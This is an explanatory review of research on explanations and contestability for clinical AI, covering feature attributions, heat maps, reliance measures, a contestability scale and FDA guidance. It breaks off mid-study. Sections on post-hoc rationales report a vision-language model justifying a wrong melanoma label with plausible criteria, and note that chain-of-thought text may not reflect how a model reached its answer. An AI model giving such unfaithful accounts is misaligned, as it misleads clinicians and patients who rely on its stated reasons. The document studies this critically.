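# Explanations and ways to contest AI in clinical decision support: what the studies show

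## What is an explanation of a clinical AI output, and what does it mean to contest one?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple kinds for decades, such as warnings that two drugs interact or reminders that a screening test is due. AI versions take two main forms. The first is a model trained on many labelled examples to do a single task, turning one type of input (such as a skin photograph or a set of blood results) into one type of output (such as a label or a probability). The second is a general language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which accepts whatever text or images the clinician supplies and answers in prose. A single-task model returns only its label or number unless its developers add a way to explain it. A language model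 can give reasons for almost any answer, but it is hard to tell how much to rely on them.

An explanation of a clinical AI output is any accompanying information about why the software produced the output or what supports it. To contest an output is to challenge it on stated grounds and get it reviewed or changed. A doctor who sees only the word "melanoma" can disagree with the diagnosis, but an explanation would also let them challenge the specific reasons or evidence behind it.

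### One mole, five explanations

Suppose a family doctor photographs a dark, slightly uneven mole and a classifier labels it "melanoma". In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built four displays for cases like this and tested them on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

The simplest display gives the prediction with the model's confidence, such as "melanoma, 87%". This hardly counts as a reason, because the doctor learns how confident the model is but not what in the photograph led to the label. The 87% is accurate as a probability only if about 87 in every 100 lesions with that score turn out to be melanomas.

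A heat map colours the regions of a photograph that most influenced the output. Heat maps are among the most common explanations in dermatology, according to *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025). Xu and colleagues used a standard method called Grad-CAM. The late layers of an image classifier hold coarse grids of numbers, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the melanoma score would change if the activity in each grid rose, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The doctor might see red along one edge of the mole. This shows where the model was sensitive but not which feature it responded to, because the border, the colour or a stray hair could each produce the same red patch.

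With similar-case retrieval, the doctor sees past images that resemble the new one. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, every retrieved image had the same label as the prediction. If the model predicts that a mole is melanoma, the doctor therefore sees only melanomas, even though some harmless moles may look just as similar. A doctor who doubts the prediction would probably want to see those harmless moles. Which images count as similar also depends on what is compared. The retrieval method in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* can match images on a chosen measurement, such as the area of the lesion, as well as on general appearance.

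A written rationale gives reasons for an AI output in words, for example that a mole is asymmetrical, has a ragged border and contains several colours. Doctors learn these same criteria for melanoma, which makes the text easy to follow and believe.

The fifth kind, which was not in that experiment and belongs mainly to language models, is an answer with citations, such as "suspicious for melanoma, refer for biopsy" with links to a guideline and a journal article. The doctor can check whether the sources exist and support the advice. But a guideline can only support the general claim that asymmetric, many-coloured moles need a biopsy. The claim that this mole is asymmetric is still based on the model's reading of the photograph.

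### Taking a risk score apart

Many clinical models use numbers from the patient's record. The usual explanation of their output is a feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For example, a hypothetical model estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from four inputs. Its average estimate across a reference group of patients is 8%, but its estimate for one patient is 18%. The attribution divides the 10-point difference among the four inputs.

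| Input | Contribution (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Average risk in the reference group | 8 |
| Current smoker | +5 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Raised BNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) | +3 |
| Low body weight | −2 |
| This patient's risk | 18 |

The sum is 8 + 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 18. In general form, the prediction equals a baseline plus one term per input:

prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

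Dividing the credit is hard when inputs interact. Suppose that knowing only that the patient smokes moves the model's estimate from 8% to 12%, knowing only the blood pressure moves it from 8% to 11%, and knowing both moves it to 17%. If smoking is added first, it gets 4 points and blood pressure gets the remaining 5. If blood pressure is added first, it gets 3 and smoking gets 6. The most common solution, Shapley values, averages over all orders. Smoking gets (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 and blood pressure gets (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, as in the table. The other two inputs add the same amount in any order, so they need no averaging.

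The contributions depend on the reference group. The same patient would get a much smaller term for smoking if compared with a group of heavy smokers. The terms also describe the model's arithmetic, not the patient's body, so the "+5" for smoking does not mean that quitting would lower this person's real risk by five points.

### Reasons taken from the model and reasons written afterwards

A feature attribution comes from the model's own behaviour, since the method includes or leaves out inputs and records how the output changes. A Grad-CAM heat map likewise comes from the classifier's internal numbers. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, one model classified the photograph and a separate vision-language model, GPT-4V, then wrote a rationale for that classification, so the rationale played no part in producing the label.

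This matters most when the label is wrong. In one case from Xu and colleagues, the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, an irregular but benign mole, as melanoma. The accompanying text still matched the mole's features to the melanoma criteria, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". They found that the rationales rarely contained invented clinical signs. More often, the rationales relied on ambiguous criteria that the lesion only partly met, which is harder for a reader to notice than an outright error.

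Faithfulness, the property missing here, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. It is separate from whether the explanation is medically sound. If a classifier has learned to associate melanoma with the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious lesions, a heat map that highlights the ruler is faithful and very useful, even though a ruler is not medical evidence of melanoma. A rationale can also describe a mole perfectly and have no connection to the model's output. Expert ratings of correctness and informativeness, such as those three dermatologists gave the explanations in the Xu experiment, do not measure faithfulness. Testing it requires changing the feature that the explanation names and checking whether the output changes.

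Some developers design the system so that its stated reasons determine its output. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) first predicts whether each of several recognised melanoma characteristics is present, and outputs "melanoma" only if it detects at least two. The characteristics shown on the screen are therefore the ones that determined the diagnosis, although why the network detected a given characteristic is still opaque. The link is looser in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), where a language model writes the report from scores that the image model assigned to medical concepts. The text can still depart from those scores.

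Chain-of-thought explanations, the step-by-step rationales that a language model writes alongside its answer, are not necessarily faithful to how the model reached that answer, even though the same model produced both. The model can reach an answer through computations that the text never mentions, and the steps may still read well.

### Contesting, overriding, appealing and recourse

Four responses to an AI output are easy to confuse, but the example of the patient with the 18% risk helps distinguish them. Suppose the software recommends a statin for that patient.

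- The doctor *overrides* the output by not prescribing one. The doctor may or may not give grounds, and the score stays as it was.
- The doctor *contests* the output by objecting that the blood pressure reading came from a day when the patient was in severe pain, entering a better reading and getting the risk recalculated. A patient who spots the bad reading can contest on the same ground.
- The patient *appeals* if someone has already made a decision on the strength of the score, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a treatment, and the patient asks a person or body with the power to reverse it to look again. An appeal is one formal route for contesting.
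- The patient seeks *recourse* by giving up smoking, so that the next score comes out lower. Recourse accepts that the output was right about the facts and changes the facts.

Overrides are easy to count from hospital records, but the count is weak evidence of whether anyone could contest the AI's output. A doctor who ignores every alert, for example, overrides constantly without contesting any of them.

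Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the idea for clinical tools in *Designing contestability*. While designing software to assess and train psychotherapists, they proposed "contestability" as a principle for any system that evaluates human behaviour. The therapists would contest the software's assessments of their own work, which is quite different from a patient disputing a diagnosis.

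### What a patient would need to know

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient and from European data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated profiling and a right to contest certain automated decisions. They use the second right to interpret the first, so an explanation is good enough when it allows the person to contest. They consider a right merely to say "I disagree" empty, and list thirteen items of information, under four headings, that would make contesting effective.

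| What the patient can contest | Interest it protects | Information required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of health data | Privacy, and safety from wrong or outdated data | Types of data used; their sources |
| Bias | Freedom from discrimination | Training data; who labelled them; what bias tests the system went through |
| Performance | Safety from misdiagnosis | Accuracy; how testers measured it; key inputs behind this diagnosis; alternative diagnoses and their probabilities; what would lead to reconsideration |
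| Division of work between AI and clinicians | Safety from a badly organised process | What the AI did; what the clinicians did; who is responsible |

For the patient with the mole, the second row might show that nearly all the training photographs were of light skin. If the patient has dark skin, that is a ground for contesting the output. Ploug and Holm would then also give the patient a right to have bias investigated in their own case, for instance by running the system again on suitably altered inputs.

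They expect most patients to be content with the doctor's own explanation, and do not want clinicians to read thirteen items to everyone. Patients must always be told that AI advice played a part. Developers and hospitals must have the other items ready in case a patient asks, and hospitals must train staff to help patients judge whether they have a case.

Ploug and Holm also argue that contestability requires less than full explainability. On one strict view, a model is explainable only if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, which would rule out deep neural networks. Contestability requires only facts about how the developers built and tested the system, plus the key inputs behind the diagnosis, so they conclude that it does not reduce accuracy. This seems right for most of the items on their list, but too quick for the key inputs. With a deep network, those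 have to be identified by a heat map, an attribution or a similar method, and the result is only as good as the method is faithful to the model. A patient who receives an unfaithful reason will contest the wrong thing. Ploug and Holm also argue from patients' interests and do not test whether people who had all thirteen items could use them.

### Why regulators and others ask for explanations

The usual argument for explanations is that they help people catch mistakes. Ploug and Holm point out that without some view of the reasons for a diagnosis, it is hard to tell whether two patients got different diagnoses because they differ medically or because the system is biased. They cite a widely used health care algorithm in which correcting racial bias would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

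In the United States there is also a legal reason. In 2016 Congress amended the medical device law to exempt some decision support software from regulation as a device. The statute, published on govinfo, sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" rather than rely primarily on them.

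The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm and what data they used. The output should give relevant details of the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values. Developers may meet the same goal in other ways.

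The FDA treats the two running examples differently. The mole classifier analyses an image, so it remains a device however good its explanations are. The FDA's own examples include a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against it if it meets the other conditions. A tool that uses the same inputs to predict an event within 24 hours remains under oversight. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the tool's output, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined which decisions count as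 time-critical.

Software that advises patients or caregivers also counts as a device, so the exemption gives developers a reason to explain outputs to clinicians but not to patients. The exemption also depends on what the software is *intended* to make possible. Under the guidance, some developers may need usability testing, but the statute doesn't specify how often clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation must notice when it is bad.

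Regulation is less settled for language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

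## How do researchers measure understanding, reliance and the ability to contest?

The American exemption for decision support software depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Researchers have to test people to find out whether clinicians who review that basis catch the bad recommendations, and the result depends a good deal on what they measure. A doctor can like an explanation but misunderstand it, or understand it and still follow a bad recommendation.

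*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) sorted 82 user studies by the properties they measured. Every study used a working AI model rather than a simulated one, and 75 had participants with medical training.

| Property | Studies (of 82) | How researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | Mostly self-report |
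| Trust | 31 | Mostly rating questions |
| Performance on the task | 23 | Comparison with the correct answers |
| Confidence in one's decision | 22 | Mostly ratings |
| Mental workload | 20 | Mostly questionnaires |
| Speed | 12 | Timing in eight studies |
| Satisfaction | 11 | Rating questions |
| Reliance | 2 | A rating question; interviews |

The last row understates how many studies measured reliance, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand the decision to the machine and count changes of mind separately. Six studies measured how much people's answers changed after they saw an explanation. Four more measured how often people agreed with the system or how far their view of its output shifted. Even with these studies included, only about one study in eight looked at whether explanations changed anyone's judgement.

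A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have already tested, for instance to check that people understand the items and that the scores measure what they should. The review gives no overall count of these, but it reports that researchers wrote their own questions in most studies and reused questions from earlier work in almost none. Five of the 20 studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a well-known standard questionnaire for mental workload. Because so many scales were home-made, a trust score of 4 out of 5 in one study is hard to compare with a 4 in another.

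### What ratings can show

Ratings are easy to collect and capture things that behaviour does not, such as whether a doctor would want to use a tool again. Doctors in a busy clinic probably won't keep using an explanation that irritates them. But it is a problem when researchers treat a rating as evidence of something else. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected 85 reported relations between properties, most of which connected one kind of perception with another, such as trust with the intention to use a system.

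Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) from its utility (whether it helps them reach a goal). Ratings mostly capture plausibility, so a coherent rationale for a wrong diagnosis can score very well.

The TAIGHA scale (Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice) gives an idea of how closely even a carefully built trust questionnaire tracks behaviour. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was developed. A language model wrote 60 candidate statements, an automated procedure cut these to 28, and ratings from ten experts cut them to ten. Five statements measure trust ("I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice") and five measure distrust ("I feel tense about taking the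 AI's advice into account"). A short version has two of each.

Kopka and colleagues then tested the scale on 385 adults in the UK. Each person read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days, and looking after the problem at home. They then read AI-generated advice, chose again and filled in the scale. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's, trust correlated with switching to the AI's choice at r = 0.35 and distrust at r = −0.19.

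A correlation of 0.35 means that trust scores account for about 12% of the variation in who switched (0.35² ≈ 0.12). For an older general scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, the correlation was 0.24. Kopka and colleagues see the higher correlation as an advantage of asking about a specific piece of health advice. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.20 to 0.49 against 0.09 to 0.39), so the advantage is not well established.

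The timing of the questionnaire is also a problem, because people who had just switched may have reported a level of trust that matched their decision. A switch counted as reliance whether the advice was right or wrong, so the test didn't measure whether reliance was appropriate. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour alongside trust wherever possible. They validated the scale only on laypeople, and clinicians may answer differently.

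### Testing comprehension

In a comprehension test, researchers ask participants questions that have right answers instead of asking whether they understand. Participants typically see some cases with explanations, then predict the model's output for a new case or for an earlier case with one input changed. The researchers compare each prediction with the model's actual output.

A doctor could call a chart "easy to read" and still misinterpret it. For the patient with the 18% cardiovascular risk, the chart shows that raised BNP added 3 points. If the BNP were normal, the model's estimate would probably be a little below 15%. This is because the 3 points compare the patient with the average of a reference group that includes some people with raised BNP, and a normal value is better than that average. Many people would simply subtract 3 and answer 15%.

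Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study they describe, most of the experts could pick out the main influences on a prediction from a chart, but the chart did not explain the model's behaviour to them. Yet 17 of the 33 studies of understanding relied on self-report alone, and only two used questionnaires that tested people's mental model of the system.

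Comprehension tests need a comparison group that sees no explanations, because an experienced doctor may predict the model's output from medical knowledge alone. The tests also don't measure whether someone can make the correct diagnosis, since a person who can predict that the model will classify a mole as melanoma may not know whether it is melanoma.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

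*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most of them outside medicine. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. Accuracy matters most to patients, but a single figure can hide harm from the AI's advice.

Suppose a doctor looks at 200 photographs of moles, decides each time whether the mole is melanoma, sees the AI's answer and decides again. Before seeing the AI's answers, the doctor is right on 140 and wrong on 60.

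- Of the 60 wrong answers, the AI is right on 40, and the doctor switches on 30 of those.
- Of the 140 right answers, the AI is wrong on 20. The doctor holds firm on 8 and gives up the right answer on 12.

If the doctor changes nothing when the AI agrees, the number of right answers rises from 140 to 140 + 30 − 12 = 158, and accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The AI looks like a clear success, although 12 patients got a worse decision because of it.

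In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that keep the gains and the losses apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

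Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

This doctor is good at accepting correction and poor at resisting bad advice. The table lists all eight possible outcomes, with the labels Raees and Papangelis give for an older, "traditional" classification.

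| First decision | AI | Final decision | Cases | Traditional label | Counts towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | RAIR (lowers it) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate | RAIR (raises it) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | RSR (lowers it) |
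| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate | RSR (raises it) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Neither |
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate | Neither |

RAIR and RSR leave out the 140 cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, agreement doesn't clearly show whether a person relied on the system. That is fair, but in 20 of those cases both were wrong, and a doctor may be especially unlikely to recheck a mistake that the AI appeared to confirm.

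For these 200 cases, the two measures determine the final result:

right final decisions = 120 + (40 × RAIR) + (20 × RSR)

A doctor who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and would get 160 cases right. Our doctor got two fewer, so the doctor's own judgement made the combination slightly worse than the AI alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when RAIR and RSR together let the person and the AI outperform either one alone. To meet that standard with a RAIR of 75%, our doctor would have to keep their own answer in at least 11 of the 20 cases instead of 8.

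Researchers need to report both RAIR and RSR because explanations can raise one while lowering the other, which a study reporting only RAIR would miss. *Explain To Decide* summarises an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than feature-based explanations did. They also led to an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation did. These ranges are wide, so the effects could be trivial or large.

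Three other measures are common. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer, here 182 ÷ 200 = 91%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer, here 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. Accuracy with initial disagreement, the only one of the three that takes correctness into account, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person's final decision was correct, here 38 ÷ 60 = 63%.

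"Over-reliance" rates are hard to compare across papers because different formulas can give the same doctor very different results. Under the traditional labels, the doctor in our example ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 32 of the 40 cases where the AI erred, or 80%. Leaving out the cases where the doctor was already wrong gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 12 by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20%.

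When the answer is a number rather than a label, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 18% and settles on 14%. The weight of advice is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, because the doctor moved halfway to the model's estimate. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) The measure shows how much the advice influenced the doctor, but not whether the doctor was right to follow it. It is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the model's.

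### Time, attention and confidence

Process measures record what people do while making a decision. Interaction logs show whether a doctor opened the explanation, and timing shows how long they spent on it. When a doctor is assessing a mole, eye tracking can show whether they looked at it before the heat map. These data can reveal that an explanation had no effect because nobody read it, which an accuracy score cannot do. They are much weaker evidence of what a person was thinking, since a long look can mean careful checking or confusion.

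Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often add features meant to make people think harder about advice but barely measure how people engage with those features. When such a feature fails, researchers can't easily tell whether people thought harder to no effect or clicked past it.

Confidence calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. It matters in medicine because an unsure doctor may order another test or ask a colleague, while a confident one goes ahead. To measure it, researchers need both people's confidence ratings and how often they were right at each level of confidence.

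Suppose our doctor gives a confidence level with each of the 200 final decisions.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 120 | 102 | 85% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 80 | 56 | 70% | 10 points too low |

Average confidence is 81% and overall accuracy is 79%, which looks excellent. But the doctor is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and the errors nearly cancel out. A common measure, the expected calibration error, prevents this by averaging the size of the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

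calibration error = Σ (decisions in group ÷ all decisions) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 points. Well-calibrated ratings can still be useless for deciding which cases need a second look. For example, a doctor who said "79%" every time would have a calibration error of zero.

### How the design of an experiment changes the result

RAIR and RSR require a human-first design, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used one. Four showed the advice together with the case, and some of these also had a human-first part. Human-first designs show exactly which decisions changed, but they may also affect the behaviour being measured, because a doctor who has to think about the case without help first could find bad advice easier to resist. An RSR from a human-first experiment may therefore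 be too high for a hospital whose software shows its output as soon as the image opens. In an AI-first design, researchers have to estimate the effect of the advice by comparing participants with people who worked without it.

In a within-subjects experiment, each doctor works under every condition, for example with and without explanations. This removes differences in skill between groups. But doctors may remember cases or carry habits from one condition into the next, so researchers vary the order and either use different cases or leave a gap of some weeks. A between-subjects experiment assigns each doctor to one condition, which avoids carry-over but needs many more doctors.

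Doctors are hard to recruit, so findings about reliance tend to come either from a few clinicians or from many people without clinical training. The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. They consider such samples too small for meaningful conclusions. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were about nine times larger on average, but 20 of the 22 used laypeople or online crowd workers.

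Measuring RSR also requires enough wrong advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who sees 20 cases will encounter about one error, which is too few. Even our doctor's 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 61%. Researchers therefore often plant errors by choosing cases that the model got wrong or by altering its output.

Planting more AI errors gives a better estimate of RSR but can distort accuracy. Suppose that the researchers make the AI wrong on 60 of the doctor's 140 right answers instead of 20, and that the doctor's RAIR stays at 75% and RSR at 40%. The doctor now gains 30 right answers and loses 36, so accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. Two papers could therefore report opposite effects of AI on the same doctor, even though the doctor's habits hadn't changed. People who see many errors may also grow suspicious and change their habits. Planted errors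 can also be unrealistic, and a wrong label that no real model would produce is probably easier to spot.

Finally, to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, a study needs a third group of doctors who see only the answer. If doctors with AI and explanations do better than doctors with no AI, the answer alone may account for the whole improvement. For example, if accuracy is 70% without AI, 79% with the answer alone and 79% with the answer and an explanation, the explanations did not improve accuracy.

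Higher appropriate reliance with explanations than without them does not necessarily mean that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns. Participants in that study received AI advice either as one combined recommendation or split into parts, with or without a written explanation. Explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the combined advice and 3.8 for the split advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

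### Scoring whether a system is open to challenge

All of these measures concern people who accept or reject advice. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored what happens when people can contest or change it. The main attempt to quantify contestability scores the system rather than its users.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, call it the Contestability Assessment Scale. It is a self-assessment with eight criteria. The assessor divides the points for each criterion by the maximum, multiplies by a weight and adds up the results:

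score = Σ weight × (points ÷ maximum points)

The total runs from 0 to 1. The last column below gives their scores for an example system that labels chest X-rays as "disease" or "no disease" and shows a heat map.

| Criterion | What earns points | Weight | Chest X-ray system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | 1 for explanations added afterwards; 2 for a model that is explainable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 = 0.150 |
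| Openness to contestation | 1 if only experts can contest; 2 if end users can too | 0.12 | 1 of 2 = 0.060 |
| Traceability | Up to 2 each for the logs' detail, accessibility, retention, documentation and error tracking | 0.12 | 6 of 10 = 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 1 if there are any | 0.12 | 1 of 1 = 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 1 for correcting single decisions; 2 for regular updates in response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 = 0.050 |
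| Auditing | 1 for internal audits; 2 for independent external ones | 0.10 | 1 of 2 = 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 1 for each of ten features | 0.07 | 2 of 10 = 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Users' agreement with ten statements | 0.07 | 25 of 50 = 0.035 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.551 |

Moreira and colleagues give explainability the most weight because they think the other criteria depend on it. Their scale gives one point to a heat map and one point to a fluent rationale from a language model that has no access to the reasoning behind the decision, so it does not reward the more faithful explanation.

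Openness concerns who may object, and traceability concerns whether anyone could later reconstruct what happened. The safeguards criterion is less clear, because the main text describes it as protection against retaliation or harm when someone contests, while the questionnaire covers mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions. Moreira and colleagues call the X-ray system's safeguards "minimal", but the system gets full marks on this criterion because the only options are none and some.

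Adaptivity covers whether objections lead to corrections or improvements, and auditing covers who checks the system. Ease of contestation is the criterion patients would notice most. Its ten features include clear routes for a challenge, deadlines, no fees, support in several languages, steps for escalation and a guarantee against retaliation. Only explanation quality requires asking users, who rate statements such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations" from 1 to 5.

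Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scale relies on subjective assessments and may not suit every field. Its weights are also a weakness. The X-ray system scores above half even though patients cannot contest its output. A system that nobody could contest could still score 0.71, with full marks for explainability, traceability, safeguards, auditing and explanation quality and zero for the rest.

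The score also doesn't depend on whether any challenges succeed, so a hospital could score close to 1 while rejecting every challenge it received. One of the ten features under ease of contestation is access to statistics on past challenges, such as success rates, but providing them earns the point however low the rates are. The paper's formal definition of contestability does include a success rate, taken from whichever group of people succeeds least often, but the scale leaves it out.

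## Do explanations help doctors who read medical images with AI?

Most experiments on AI-assisted medical decisions use images. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of an image model's output. Of the 33 studies with a dedicated measure of trust or confidence, 24 reported that explanations raised it. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic performance, 23 reported an improvement.

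But an improvement is evidence about explanations only if the comparison group saw the same AI without them. Ud Din and colleagues accept two baselines, AI without an explanation and no AI at all, and do not count how many of the 23 improvements came from each. For example, they list as a positive effect a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% in a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction alone had already raised accuracy to 87.7%, and the remaining 0.8 points could easily have been due to chance. When the heat maps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

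The results look worse for stopping clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations do this. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Most of the studies are also small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what explanations add. This second review covered 45 studies, 29 of them on images or video, and excluded any with fewer than 30 participants. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The share that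 found an improvement was 38%, compared with 68% in the imaging review. The choice of baseline probably explains only part of this difference, because the two reviews cover different studies.

Explanations did not reliably increase trust either. Of ten studies, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no change. Two of the decreases came when the AI explained incorrect advice, which is when people should trust it less. But in three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

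The results may vary so much because explanations make doctors a little more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. If so, accuracy will rise when the AI is usually right and fall when it is often wrong.

### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

The early experiments on chest X-rays used no AI. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), a radiologist wrote the diagnostic advice, and the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice, and none of the advice came with an explanation.

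Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with incorrect advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians were 38 points less accurate. 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with bad advice. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Since every case came with advice, the experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the doctors would have made without it.

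Two years later, the group tested whether a visual explanation helps. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed the same eight cases to 223 physicians. On half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist had again written the advice and also drawn the arrows. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine were 5.7 points more accurate with arrows. Radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though most of them were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

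This experiment gave physicians only correct advice and counted their answers as accurate if they agreed with it. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may just have made the advice more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues think that their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, and call for experiments that pair wrong advice with explanations.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment, with real image classifiers, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The 51 studies in the imaging review had fewer than twice as many participants combined, and they include neither this experiment nor those by Gaube and colleagues. Participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory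 failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

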